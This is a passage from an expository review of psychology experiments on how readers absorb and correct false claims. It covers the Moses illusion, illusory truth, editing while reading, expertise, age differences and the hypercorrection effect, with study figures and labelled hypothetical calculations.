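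The final test also differs, because a witness has to report what she saw, while someone taking a general-knowledge test has to say what is true. If the witness remembers that a detail came only from the written account, she has good reason to leave it out. Remembering that "Franklin" came from a story gives the test-taker a weaker reason to reject it, since most of what she knows came from things she read.

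The contrast in reading speed has a simpler explanation: slow reading can be a sign of scrutiny without causing it. The warned witnesses set their own pace and presumably slowed down because they were checking. Fazio and Marsh slowed the recordings for everyone, including people who had no intention of checking and just heard the errors for longer.

A 2026 eye-movement study, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, offers tentative support for this. Readers who took longer over the text were later less influenced by claims it had retracted, though only when the retraction did not repeat the original claim. The readers chose their own pace, and most were young women at university. The researchers say the link needs further study.

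### Warnings that give readers more to work with

Some preparation before reading does seem to help. Houghton and colleagues cite Salovich and Rapp (2020), who found that errors in stories influenced people less if they had first reflected on their own susceptibility to inaccurate information. Readers therefore may not need a reminder at every sentence. Reflecting on their own susceptibility may be more memorable than hearing that a text contains mistakes, but the result doesn't show whether that is why it helped.

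Houghton and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Cook and colleagues that combined a warning with credible information contradicting the falsehood to come. This protected readers, as recently studying the correct facts did in the experiment by Mullet, Umanath and Marsh. But a writer can supply the right answer in advance only if she knows which error the reader will meet.

A warning can also change what readers do without making their answers more accurate. Schwee, in *Reading, Inaccurate Information, and Learning in the Age of AI*, describes an experiment by Donovan and Rapp (2020) in which being able to search online reduced the number of errors readers repeated. Warned readers searched more often than unwarned ones, but the extra searching did not reduce their errors further. They may have looked up claims they already doubted without checking the plausible errors.

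The results with red print are more relevant now that software attaches warnings to particular sentences. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (2026) discusses reports that highlight passages in red as possibly written by AI and tell the teacher to review them. It argues that highlighting can make an ordinary introductory phrase look like evidence of AI writing. This would be the opposite of what happened with the stories, where readers took the highlighted errors for facts. Teachers know that red marks suspected AI writing, but they are judging who wrote a sentence, and they usually have no stored fact to check that against. The argument gives no reason to think that red print would help a reader remember Edison, and it suggests that a clearer warning label could lead people to doubt sentences that have nothing wrong with them.

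## Editing and fact-checking while reading

Someone who edits a text for mistakes has to decide whether each claim is right and, if it isn't, think of a correction. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) tested whether editing protects readers better than the warnings and red print that had failed before.

The experiments used broad claims about everyday life instead of trivia. In a 19-page story called "The Kidnapping", characters discuss topics such as whether seat belts save lives and whether brushing teeth prevents gum disease. Each reader saw eight true assertions and eight false ones. After working on puzzles for several minutes, participants judged whether statements summarizing these assertions were true in everyday life. Accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one counted as an error.

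The 28 students who simply read the story misjudged 29.4% of the statements after false assertions and 14.5% after true ones. Another 28 students read an unrelated detective story of about the same length and also misjudged 14.5%. The false assertions doubled the number of errors, while the true ones made no measurable difference, presumably because readers already believed them.

The evidence that these students knew better comes from a norming test given to 30 other students. When they saw the true and false versions of each assertion side by side, they picked the true one 92% of the time on average, but only 68% for the hardest item. The experiment didn't test what its own participants knew, so some of their errors may reflect ignorance.

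The false assertions also came with arguments. One character says that a friend's father burned to death because his seat belt trapped him in the car. A reader who later doubts seat belts may have been persuaded by this story rather than neglecting what she knows. In their last experiment, Rapp and his co-authors removed the supporting arguments, and students who only read the story still made twice as many errors after false assertions as after true ones.

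### Pencils and highlighters

In the second experiment, 28 students read the original story with a pencil and corrected any facts they thought were wrong. They changed an average of 4.25 of the eight false assertions, or 53%. Readers who checked stories sentence by sentence for errors like "Franklin" caught only about 30%, probably because those errors were much less blatant. The students with pencils also changed about one of the eight true assertions, although some of their edits to the story were stylistic.

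The students who edited the story later misjudged 18.5% of the statements after false assertions and 14.1% after true ones. The gap was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 14.9 among the students who had only read the story. But the two groups came from separate experiments with 28 people each, and only one of the three statistical analyses found that the gap was reliably smaller for the students who edited. A gap can be statistically significant in one small experiment and not in another even if editing does nothing.

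The last experiment made a better comparison by randomly assigning 96 students to read the story, highlight its errors or correct them.

| Task | Errors after true assertions | Errors after false assertions | Average reading time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading only | 9.4% | 19.5% | 19 min 41 s |
| Highlighting errors | 12.5% | 12.5% | 22 min 53 s |
| Correcting errors | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24 min 8 s |

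The effect of false assertions differed between the tasks by more than chance would easily explain, though the difference fell just short of significance in the analysis that treated the assertions as a sample. Highlighting eliminated the ten-point gap, but about three of those points came from additional errors after true assertions. That increase could be due to chance, or highlighting may have made some readers suspicious of true claims as well. When readers corrected the text, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer errors after false assertions.

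Students who corrected the story spent over four minutes longer on it than those who only read it. The difference between the tasks remained after the researchers adjusted for reading time. This adjustment can't show what the students who only read would have done with four more minutes, but the slowed-down recordings described earlier suggest that extra time alone would not have helped them.

Highlighting errors helped readers, but printing phrases in red made them repeat more errors. This may be because students had to decide that a claim was wrong before highlighting it, whereas the red phrases were already marked for them.

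### Marked and missed errors

Later, the students who had corrected the story misjudged 4.0% of the false assertions they had marked and 26.8% of those they had missed. For students who had highlighted, the figures were 2.4% and 22.6%. Students who had only read the story misjudged 19.5% of the false assertions, which was not reliably different from the rate for those the other students had missed. Rapp and colleagues conclude that trying to evaluate a text helps readers only when they catch the error.

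But the readers chose which assertions to mark. A student who is certain that seat belts save lives will probably cross out the claim that they don't, and she would probably have rejected it later even if she hadn't marked it. If she is unsure about another claim, she is more likely to leave it unmarked and to misjudge it on the test. Marked assertions would therefore have lower error rates than missed ones even if marking had no effect.

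Random assignment allows a rough estimate of how much of the difference comes from this selection. If correcting errors had no effect, the students assigned to do it would have made as many mistakes overall as those who only read. They made fewer than half as many, so selection can't explain the whole difference.

Suppose the task helped only with the false assertions students marked. They missed 29% of the false assertions and misjudged 26.8% of those, which accounts for 7.8 percentage points of their overall error rate. Students who only read would have the same error rate on these harder assertions, so the other 11.7 points of their 19.5% total would come from misjudging 16.5% of the remaining assertions. Marking would then have lowered the error rate for those assertions from 16.5% to 4.0%. This 12.5-point benefit is a little over half of the 22.8-point difference between marked and missed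 assertions.

This estimate is rough, partly because the rates for marked and missed assertions come only from students who marked some and missed others. The 26.8% is based on at most about 75 judgments.

Selection also weakens the claim that the task did nothing for missed errors. Missed assertions were probably harder than average, so students who only read would have misjudged more than 19.5% of them. If that figure were 35%, for example, 26.8% would be an improvement, and looking for errors would have helped a little even when students didn't find them.

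### When the experimenter chooses what to check

Selection is less of a problem when experimenters decide which claims people evaluate. In *Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information*, Salovich (2022) had 171 people read general-knowledge statements one at a time. Some rated each statement's accuracy, and others rated how interesting it was. All then answered open questions about the same facts, so the experiment measured whether people adopted the claims.

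After reading false statements about well-known facts, people who had rated the statements for interest gave the planted error 15% of the time, compared with 8% for those who had rated them for accuracy. Both groups rarely gave these errors after unrelated statements, so suggestibility, the increase in errors after false statements, was about 14 percentage points in the interest group and 6 in the accuracy group. After false statements, the accuracy group answered 78% of these easy questions correctly, compared with 65% for the interest group. But the accuracy group also did 6 points better on easy questions after unrelated statements, so rating accuracy probably accounts for only about half of that 13-point difference.

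After reading true statements about well-known facts, people who had rated accuracy answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for those who had rated interest. So rating accuracy didn't just make people reluctant to answer. They were more like the selective readers in the earlier example than the cautious ones.

For obscure facts, rating accuracy reduced planted errors from 24% to 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. Salovich concludes that evaluation helps only when people have relevant knowledge. The errors alone are weak support for this, since the 5-point drop is not much smaller than the 7-point drop for well-known facts. The correct answers are stronger evidence because they rose by 13 points for well-known facts but barely changed for obscure ones, as one would expect if rating accuracy helps people recall what they already know.

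In a second experiment, 78 people rated half the statements for accuracy and half for interest, in a random order. Salovich reports that evaluation helped even when people did not rate every statement for accuracy. Participants didn't choose which statements to evaluate, so selection is a less likely explanation for this result than for the difference between marked and missed errors. The result also suggests that occasional questions about accuracy can keep readers checking.

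People may start checking without being asked about accuracy. In another of Salovich's experiments, participants rated only how interesting the statements were, but those who knew that the researchers were monitoring their use of false information repeated fewer errors and gave more correct answers than those who didn't. In *Preventing belief in misinformation*, Fazio suggests that the social pressure of being evaluated may motivate people to do the harder thinking that checking requires. She leaves open whether people can learn to check habitually or will always need reminders.

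### Judging truth before a claim is repeated

Rating a claim's accuracy can also keep repetition from making a known falsehood seem truer. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, had people rate statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" for either interest or truth. Everyone then rated the truth of those statements and new ones on a six-point scale.

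In the first experiment, which used 103 people and mostly well-known facts, participants who had first rated how interesting the statements were later gave repeated falsehoods an average truth rating of 2.85 and new ones 2.69. Those who had first rated how true the statements were gave them 2.69 and 2.74, a difference that could easily be chance. The truth raters had spent longer on each statement (5.6 seconds instead of 4.1), so perhaps any task that took more thought would have worked as well.

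To test this, the researchers added obscure facts. At the end of the third and fourth experiments, which had 68 and 89 students, they also checked what each student knew. The table shows how much higher participants rated repeated falsehoods than new ones.

| First rating and delay before the second | Participant knew the fact | Participant did not know it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interest, no delay | +0.29 | +0.14 |
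| Truth, no delay | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Interest, two days | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Truth, two days | −0.09 | +0.17 |

Rating claims for truth first removed the effect of repetition only for facts that people knew, and this benefit lasted at least two days. Extra time or thought can't explain this, because it should also have helped with facts they didn't know. Repeating their earlier ratings can't explain it either, because that would have removed the effect for unknown facts too.

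The second experiment fits this account less well. It used norms to estimate which facts people knew and asked for a "true" or "false" answer. Among the 99 students, repetition increased "true" answers to falsehoods about obscure facts by 12 percentage points for those who had first rated interest and by 5 points for those who had first rated truth. For falsehoods about well-known facts, repetition increased "true" answers by 10 points in the interest group and reduced them by 3 points in the truth group. Rating truth therefore seemed to help somewhat even with obscure facts, and the difference in how much it helped with the two kinds of fact could have been due to chance.

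The later experiments tested knowledge only after the ratings, which can make repetition look less harmful for known facts. But this bias should appear whichever rating people gave first, so it is unlikely to explain why only the people who first rated truth were unaffected by repetition.

Calvillo and Smelter (2020) extended the finding to news headlines in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*. In two experiments with 575 people in total, repetition had less effect on how accurate headlines later seemed when people had rated their accuracy on first reading. This is consistent with the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues.

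### Claims about brands that don't exist

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that people benefit from judging a claim even when no relevant fact exists for them to recall. They wrote claims about products from invented brands, such as Yabu and Sentis, and labeled some as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. If people benefited because judging a claim brought a relevant fact to mind, they should have benefited little here.

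In their first experiment, 527 people just read 60 of the claims. After a short arithmetic task, they rated those claims as truer than new ones. In the second, 519 people judged the truth of each claim as they read it, and their later ratings of repeated and new claims did not reliably differ. The sample was large enough to detect quite a small effect of repetition. Whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the claims made no reliable difference.

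The two results come from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to judge the claims or only read them. But the researchers recruited both groups in the same way and used the same materials, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain why the effect disappeared.

Bell and colleagues suggest that when people judge a claim, they store their verdict of "true" or "false" with it. If they can recall the verdict later, they don't need to rely on how familiar the claim feels. As this predicts, people who had judged the claims rated those labeled as advertising lower on the later test, while people who had only read them did not reliably do so. The difference was very small, so participants can't have recalled the labels or their verdicts very often.

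Remembering an earlier judgment of a claim and knowing the relevant fact could both protect people from the effect of repetition. People can judge a claim without knowing the fact, but the protection from that judgment seems to fade. Bell and colleagues cite an experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the effect returned after a week, even though people had initially judged whether the statements were true. According to Brashier and colleagues, that experiment used ambiguous statements, so participants had little relevant knowledge. Someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal can work out the answer again after forgetting her earlier judgment. No experiment has yet compared known and unknown facts after a week, so it isn't certain that knowledge makes the protection last longer.

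This still leaves a conflict over obscure facts, because remembering their verdicts should have protected the students who didn't know Billy the Kid's last name. They may have had no real opinion about the name, and so no verdict to remember. People can more easily judge claims about an unfamiliar brand of shampoo or vitamin drink, because they know roughly what such products do and how companies advertise them.

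Removing the effect of repetition doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. People who judged claims about nonexistent products on first reading became more consistent, but those claims had no correct answers, and people can also be consistent in accepting false claims.

### Guessing first and learning the answer afterward

People without relevant knowledge might benefit from finding out right away whether their judgment was correct. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *Are you sure?*, tested this as a way of learning history. In their "truth-checking" task, students guessed whether statements were true and then saw the answer. Other students read the same statements already labeled "true" or "false", and in the first two experiments a third group read only the true ones.

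A history instructor had chosen facts that students were unlikely to know. Of the 50 statements, 40 were true and ten were false. Afterward, everyone filled in missing words from the true statements, then chose between the true and false versions of the other ten. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment and task | Missing words recalled | True version chosen |
|---|---:|---:|
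| First, true statements only | 48% | 66% |
| First, labels given | 47% | 72% |
| First, truth-checking | 45% | 74% |
| Second, true statements only | 42% | 67% |
| Second, labels given | 37% | 68% |
| Second, truth-checking | 50% | 65% |
| Third, labels given | 36% | 68% |
| Third, truth-checking | 40% | 59% |

Truth-checking reliably improved recall only in the second experiment. In the first, students looked for one false statement in each group of five, so they could stop thinking once they had picked one. The second experiment showed the statements one at a time, which may have made students think about each one. But the third experiment did this too, and its gain in recall was small enough to be due to chance. The main difference between the second and third experiments was that the third included a 12-minute video before the test.

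In the third experiment, truth-checking also made students more likely to choose the false version. They scored 59%, while students in the earlier experiments who had never seen the false statements scored 66% and 67%. The earlier students were different groups tested without a delay, so the comparison is only suggestive. The third experiment also excluded 63 of its 228 participants because of software problems or because they had answered none of the recall questions.

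The students' first guesses may help explain this result. They could hardly tell true statements from false ones and usually guessed "true". By a rough calculation from their scores in the third experiment, they initially accepted about eight in ten of the false statements. They were corrected immediately, but if readers store verdicts, they would have had two conflicting verdicts to remember for each of these statements, their own guess and then the correction. Arcos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

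Truth-checking also took longer. In the second experiment, students who checked the statements spent an average of 8.5 seconds on each true one, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who saw the labels from the start. The students who checked remembered more in total but learned less per second of study.

The feedback marked statements as false but didn't include the correct answers. A student who learned that tomatoes did not originally come from Ecuador still didn't know the right answer was Peru, so she had nothing to recall in place of "Ecuador". The students who edited Rapp's story usually knew the correct fact, because anyone who crosses out the claim that seat belts increase deaths already knows that they save lives.

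## Experts, older adults and children as readers of false claims

Judging claims while reading helps most with facts the reader already knows, so specialists reading about their own subject should be especially hard to fool. In 1990, Reder and Cleeremans predicted that people with biblical training would not fall for the Moses question. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to look for errors while answering questions from both subjects. One biology question was "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?", where "helium" should be "hydrogen". A history question asked in which US state the forty-niners, the gold seekers of 1849, had searched for oil.

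In *Why you stink at fact-checking*, Fazio (2018) explains that the biology students were less likely than the history students to answer the distorted biology questions, and that the reverse was true for history. Even so, Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016) report that specialists missed about a third of the errors. That figure may include errors about facts the specialists didn't know. If they didn't know one fact in ten and missed every error about those facts, they missed about 26% of the errors they could have corrected. The Duke undergraduates described earlier missed 41%, but they answered different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

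Specialists were also less likely to repeat errors from their own field on a later general-knowledge test. They repeated only a small portion of the errors they had not noticed while reading. A biologist who overlooks "helium" where a text about water should say "hydrogen" will usually still answer "hydrogen" when asked what water contains besides oxygen.

### Why expertise helps

Specialists might do better because they know more facts, because they recall them more readily, or because they read more critically. Both groups answered both sets of questions, which rules out a general difference in how critically they read. If graduate students in biology were simply more careful readers, they would also have done better on the history questions. But people may read more critically in their own subject, perhaps because they would be embarrassed to miss an error in it, and the experiment can't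 rule that out.

Specialists could catch many more errors than outsiders just because they know more facts. Suppose specialists know 95% of the facts in their field and outsiders know 70%. Suppose also that everyone misses 40% of the errors about facts they know and all the errors about facts they don't. Specialists will then miss 43% of the errors and outsiders 58%, although both groups are equally good at using what they know. Comparing the groups only on facts that both know would remove this advantage, but specialists might still recall those facts faster.

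Other experiments suggest that knowing the relevant fact, or having just studied it, does not help much. Reder and Kusbit's participants fell for nearly as many distorted questions when they had just studied the answers. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier report on the story experiment in which readers pressed a key to flag errors. Readers flagged 35% of the false sentences about easy facts and 31% of those about hard ones, although in earlier norms about 70% of people had known the easy facts and only 15% the hard ones. Readers also flagged about a fifth of the sentences that contained no error, so some of their correct flags must have been guesses.

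Specialists may benefit from knowing about the wrong word as well as the right one. A biology student probably knows that helium hardly reacts with anything, which makes it a poor match for water. Similarly, asking people which sea Moses parted made them better at noticing that he didn't belong on the ark. Nobody has tested this explanation with specialists, but it would fit the proposal by Beucler and colleagues that people have both correct and incorrect intuitions about a distorted question. Expertise could strengthen the correct intuition without removing the incorrect one.

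Cantor and Marsh also bolded and underlined the key words. The specialists still missed errors, so they probably weren't skipping over the incorrect words. The emphasis helped them no more than it helped the other students, but this doesn't show whether the specialists' advantage comes from closer attention. If it does, emphasis should help the other students more, which the reported result doesn't rule out.

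### New claims in a familiar field

Expertise may offer less protection against false claims that don't contradict anything the reader knows. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier describe an experiment by Van Overschelde and Healy (2001) in which people learned made-up details about real baseball players, for example that Sammy Sosa likes to read John Steinbeck. Baseball experts remembered more of these details than novices did, although the details had nothing to do with the game. People who know a lot about a subject can connect a new claim, true or false, to more of what they already know.

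New claims can also seem familiar to people who know the field. According to the British Psychological Society, Atir and colleagues ran five studies in which they asked 570 participants how familiar they were with various terms, some of them invented. People who knew more about a subject were more likely to say they recognized invented terms from it. For instance, someone who knows real biological terms may find the invented term "meta-toxin" familiar.

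A specialist may therefore be good at rejecting "helium" but still quick to absorb a false result from a study she hasn't read. Cantor and Marsh's questions contradicted established facts, so they could test only how well participants rejected errors like "helium". Their participants were also still in training, unlike the medical experts who check AI answers.

### Older adults

Older adults usually have more general knowledge than younger adults, but they tend to remember recent events less well. PsyPost describes a review by Umanath and Marsh suggesting that older people use what they know to fill gaps in their memory of events.

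Older adults missed errors in distorted questions (the Moses illusion) more often than younger adults did, even though they knew more. On questions about facts that had not come up earlier in the experiment, they answered 84% correctly, compared with 74% for the younger adults. One possible reason they missed more errors is that checking takes more effort with age. PsyPost reports an argument by the psychologist Thomas Hess that older people may be less willing to spend limited mental resources on tasks that are difficult or don't matter to them personally.

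The older adults were nevertheless less likely to adopt the errors they had read. When the researchers later asked them directly, they correctly answered 77% of the questions they had seen in distorted form, compared with 66% for the younger adults.

Compared with the questions on new facts, the older adults' score fell by 7 points and the younger adults' by 8. The distorted questions therefore disrupted correct recall about equally in both groups, and the older adults stayed ahead mainly because they knew more to begin with. That knowledge helped them produce the correct answer, "Noah", though it did little to help them notice the error, "Moses".

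Experiments with stories have given similar results. Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005) had younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease listen to and read stories containing correct and incorrect facts. The incorrect facts misled the healthy older adults. But older adults use fewer of a story's errors as answers than younger adults do, and three experiments in *Age differences in suggestibility to contradictions of demonstrated knowledge* (Umanath, 2016) examined why. The older participants consistently showed more knowledge beforehand and could retrieve even more of it as time passed.

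Better detection probably doesn't explain this. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier cite a story experiment by Umanath and Marsh (2012) as one of the experiments in which older adults were no better than younger adults at detecting errors about known facts. Older adults' weaker memory for the story may explain more. In the invented example below, an older reader rejects fewer errors than a younger one but also forgets more of those she accepts.

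| | Younger reader | Older reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors rejected while reading | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the remaining errors remembered later | 50% | 35% |
| Errors available as answers on the test | 35% | 28% |

Older readers remember fewer of the false claims they read than younger readers do, even though they are worse at rejecting them. If they are also better at recalling the right answers, they will repeat even fewer of those claims.

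Weaker memory has disadvantages too. A reader who remembers a claim but forgets that it came from a story, or that she thought it was false, loses a good reason to reject it. She will also learn less from true statements about things she didn't know. An older reader's knowledge makes the right answer easier to find. Her weaker memory can also help if she forgets the error, but it can counteract her knowledge if she remembers the error and forgets the information she needs to discount it.

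Brashier's *Heuristics for Truth Across the Lifespan* (2018) reports two experiments in which repetition made falsehoods seem truer to older adults only when they didn't know the relevant fact. Repetition influenced younger adults even when they did know it. Poor memory can't easily explain the older adults' resistance, because repetition did affect their judgments of unfamiliar claims, so they must have retained something from the first reading. When they knew the fact, they seem to have relied on that knowledge.

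The knowledge-first model predicts this, while the younger adults' answers look more like what the fluency-first model predicts. But the two age groups may not have known the facts equally well. An older adult who picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test may have known it for fifty years, whereas a student may barely recognize it. If older adults retrieve such facts more reliably, both groups could be judging claims the same way.

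Brashier also tested the concern that older people, who pay more attention to positive information, might be easily swayed by emotional appeals. She showed claims next to faces with different expressions. Negative faces made claims seem less true to young adults, but neither positive nor negative faces influenced older adults.

### Children

If weak memory can protect people from a story's errors, young children should sometimes adopt fewer of them than older children. Fazio and Marsh (2008) found this in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, in which children in their early school years listened to stories containing correct and incorrect facts and then answered general-knowledge questions. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly after hearing the correct facts, but only the older children gave the stories' errors as answers.

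The younger children had evidently been listening, because the correct facts helped them. The older children were better than the younger ones at remembering which information came from the stories, so they had not simply forgotten where the errors came from.

Fazio and Marsh explain the results by distinguishing two kinds of learning. A correct fact in a story activates something the child already has in memory, at least in part. A child who has heard that the Pacific is the largest ocean may need only a reminder to give the answer. To learn the wrong answer, "the Atlantic", the child has to form a new memory linking it with the largest ocean. Older children are better at forming new memories, so they learn both false and true facts better.

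The same distinction could explain one of the results with Alzheimer's disease. True references to relatively well-known facts helped all the groups on the later test, including people with Alzheimer's, who have difficulty forming new memories. They may have needed only a reminder of facts they had learned long before.

Experiments on memory for events have also found that older children can be more suggestible, although most studies have found the opposite. In *The malleability of developmental trends*, children aged six or seven, children aged 11 or 12, and adults watched a video and were then given false details that fitted it. The older children and adults accepted more of these details than the younger children did, perhaps because they are usually quicker to connect things by meaning. A six-year-old who doesn't connect a false detail with the rest of the scene may find it less convincing,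 or may not remember it.

Young children may still be poor at recognizing falsehoods. Researchers have found that when children look for information online, they avoid websites with typing errors but mostly don't mind ones with false statements such as "seals are bright green mammals". Children who pick up few errors from stories may therefore have good judgment or just poor memory. Experimenters could test which by adding true statements about things the children have never heard of. Children who reject errors but remember the stories well should learn these new facts, while children who remember little should learn few of them.

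Young children lose their apparent advantage when they only have to judge whether a statement is true, which is easier than recalling a name from memory. Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020) describes research in which Fazio and her team had 5-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults judge new statements and statements presented to them shortly before. Repetition increased belief to a similar degree in all three age groups, and prior knowledge did not protect them from repeated falsehoods.

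## How long learned errors last and what corrects them

A student who answers "Franklin" after reading the story may have lost the name "Edison" or may still have both names in memory. If she has lost "Edison", she will have to learn it again, but if she remembers both names, a clearer question or a reminder might be enough to help her recall the right one. The test that Fazio and colleagues gave after their stories can't distinguish these possibilities, because a wrong answer fits both.

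### Two answers to the same question

A better test asks people for both the answer they were shown and the correct one. In *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019), students at Columbia University answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After each answer, a word appeared in red for two seconds for them to learn. It was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a plausible wrong one, and in three of the five experiments nobody told them which. Later they had to recall the red word for each question, then go through the questions again and give the factually correct answers.

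Students could often recall both a false red word and the correct answer, which they should have been unable to do if the word had replaced the fact. In the fourth experiment, 40 students answered 128 questions each. When they had answered correctly and then seen a false red word, they later recalled that word 71% of the time and gave the correct answer 87% of the time. These figures add up to 158%, so students must have produced both on at least 58% of these questions.

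False words still made students somewhat less likely to give the correct answer later. When the red word had confirmed a correct answer, students gave that answer 95% of the time on the final test, 8 percentage points more often than after a false word. In the third experiment, which had only 24 students, the gap was 30 points. Some students may still have remembered the fact but changed their minds because they took the red word for a correction.

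The first two experiments support this explanation. They were almost identical, except that in the second the computer told students whether each red word was true. After a false word, students gave the correct answer 85% of the time, compared with 60% in the first experiment. However, students knew that false words appeared only after correct answers, so learning that a word was false also confirmed that they had been right.

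Story readers may remember both answers less often than the students did. The students learned the red word as a separate answer they would have to reproduce, which probably helped them keep it apart from what they knew.

### Two days and two weeks later

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found that a story's influence grew over time. This may be surprising if both memories survive, since the student has met the fact, "Edison", many times and the error, "Franklin", only once, in a story she will soon forget.

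Appel and Richter had 81 participants read either a story containing true and false assertions about real-world topics or a control story. The false assertions had a large effect on beliefs right after reading and an even larger one in a group tested two weeks later. People were less certain of their beliefs right after the story, but their certainty was back to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter conclude that readers had integrated the new beliefs into their knowledge of the world. The size of the increase in the effect is uncertain because each delay was tested on a different, fairly small group.

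The proposed reason for such an increase is that people forget the source of a claim faster than the claim itself. Suppose 80 of 100 readers remember a claim right after the story, and 60 of those discount it because they remember that it came from fiction, leaving 20 who are influenced by it. Two weeks later, only 50 remember the claim, but just 15 of them still know where they read it, so the number influenced has risen to 35.

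In the story experiments reported in *Fact learning* (2008), participants said whether they remembered learning each answer, just knew it, or found it familiar. After two days, answers they had taken from the stories shifted from "remembered" to "just known". The shift was smaller when participants took repeated tests. It was also smaller for planted errors than for correct information, so participants remembered learning the errors for somewhat longer, perhaps because some of the errors had struck them as odd.

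Forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation, because people also fail to use a source they remember. Marsh and Stanley, in a chapter on fake news, describe an experiment in which participants read statements labeled with words such as "improbable" or "unlikely". Two days later, participants saw the same statements without the labels and rated them as truer than new ones. Most could still identify the labels when the experimenters asked, but they hadn't used that information to discount the statements until prompted.

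A growing effect on beliefs also doesn't mean that more people would write "Franklin" after two weeks. They have to recall the name to write it, but they can say whether they agree with a claim based on a vague sense of having heard it.

### Why confident errors are easier to correct

When people are corrected, they are more likely to remember the right answer if they were confident in their wrong one, even though one would expect confident errors to be the hardest to correct. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. Metcalfe and Eich measured the correlation between students' confidence in a wrong answer and their later recall of the correction. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was between 0.26 and 0.32 in each of their first four experiments.

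Surprise is the usual explanation for the hypercorrection effect. Fazio (2010), in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, found that people were more likely to remember where feedback came from after confident errors and after correct answers they had been unsure of. In both cases, the feedback was unexpected.

Surprise can help people learn a falsehood too. When students in the third and fourth experiments gave a wrong answer and then saw a different wrong answer in red, they again remembered the new answer better if they had been confident in their own. In the fourth experiment, they recalled true and false replacements about equally often (53% and 54%). Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia might therefore learn "Melbourne" as readily as "Canberra".

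When students had been right, however, greater confidence in their answer did not help them remember a false red word, and in the fourth experiment it made them slightly less likely to recall it. On the final test, they were also more likely to return to correct answers they had been confident about. Confidence seems to have protected them better than it did people in the story experiment, where planted errors influenced even the answers people were surest of. But the students saw the false word just after answering, with the question still on the screen, so they could hardly avoid comparing it with their own answer, and nothing in a story prompts that comparison.

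Corrections can also wear off. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people science questions and gave them the correct answers. Half the participants answered the questions again immediately, and the other half did so a week later. After a week, people were still more likely to correct errors they had made confidently than errors they had been less sure of. But if they had forgotten the correct answer, they tended to go back to their confident errors.

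Both results can hold at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that people correct 100 confident errors and 100 hesitant ones. A week later, they have forgotten 25 of the corrections to confident errors and 40 of the corrections to hesitant ones. If they return to the old error in 60% of those 25 cases and 25% of those 40, 15 confident errors come back but only 10 hesitant ones, even though people remember more of the corrections to their confident errors. In her dissertation, Fazio found that confident errors people had corrected after feedback stayed corrected a week later, so such returns may be fairly uncommon.

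If a corrected error comes back, it must have survived the correction, which is further evidence that a new answer doesn't erase an old one. By the same logic, "Edison" should often return once "Franklin" fades, because "Edison" is the older and better-practiced answer.

### Noticing an error and replacing it

Mullet and Marsh (2015) argue in *Correcting false memories* that to correct an error, people have to notice it and have the right answer to put in its place. Their participants read sentences such as "The karate champion hit the cinderblock" and later filled in the missing verb. Many wrote "broke", which the sentence implies but doesn't state.

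In the first experiment, 78 students saw the original sentence again, either right after each answer or at least five minutes after the test. Seeing it immediately reduced these false memories from 34% of answers to 4%, while seeing it later reduced them from 33% to 9%. Delayed feedback often works better for other kinds of mistakes because it spaces out the learning, but Mullet and Marsh suggest that here the delay made it harder for students to see that the sentence differed from what they had written.

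To test this, they asked some of the 180 participants in an online experiment "Was your answer correct?" each time the sentence reappeared. Among people who got delayed feedback, those who had to answer this question went on to give false memories 10% of the time, compared with 18% for those who didn't. "Hit" and "broke" are close in meaning, as Moses and Noah are, and people can apparently read a correction without noticing that it contradicts their answer.

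The third experiment tested whether noticing an error is enough to correct it. After each answer, 57 students saw the original sentence, only the word "correct" or "incorrect", or a blank screen.

| Feedback | False memories, first test | False memories, final test | Correct answers, first test | Correct answers, final test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original sentence | 48% | 8% | 22% | 80% |
| "Correct" or "incorrect" | 46% | 32% | 21% | 28% |
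| None | 49% | 48% | 19% | 21% |

Students who were told only that they were wrong gave up some of their false memories, but they replaced more than half of those with other wrong answers. Students who saw the sentence again did better partly because they had an extra chance to study it. Mullet and Marsh think their advantage is too large for that to be the main reason, since a second chance to study usually brings smaller gains.

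These students had no other way of knowing which verb the sentence contained. A reader who learns that "Franklin" is wrong may be able to remember "Edison" herself, so being told only that an answer is incorrect might help her more than it helped the students, unless she never knew the fact.

Recalling the error may make a correction more effective. *Can we learn from errors?* describes a study by Carneiro and colleagues in which people who had falsely remembered a word from a list benefited more from feedback after trying to recall the list than after studying it again. Retrieving answers before a story did not protect readers against planted errors, but the next thing those readers saw on the subject was the error, not a correction as in the Carneiro study.

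Marsh and Stanley report that people revise false beliefs more readily when a correction states a new fact than when it only denies the old claim. A denial may not give people anything to replace the claim with. For example, "Michelangelo's David is not in Venice" doesn't tell readers which city the statue is in.

### Reasoning from information known to be retracted

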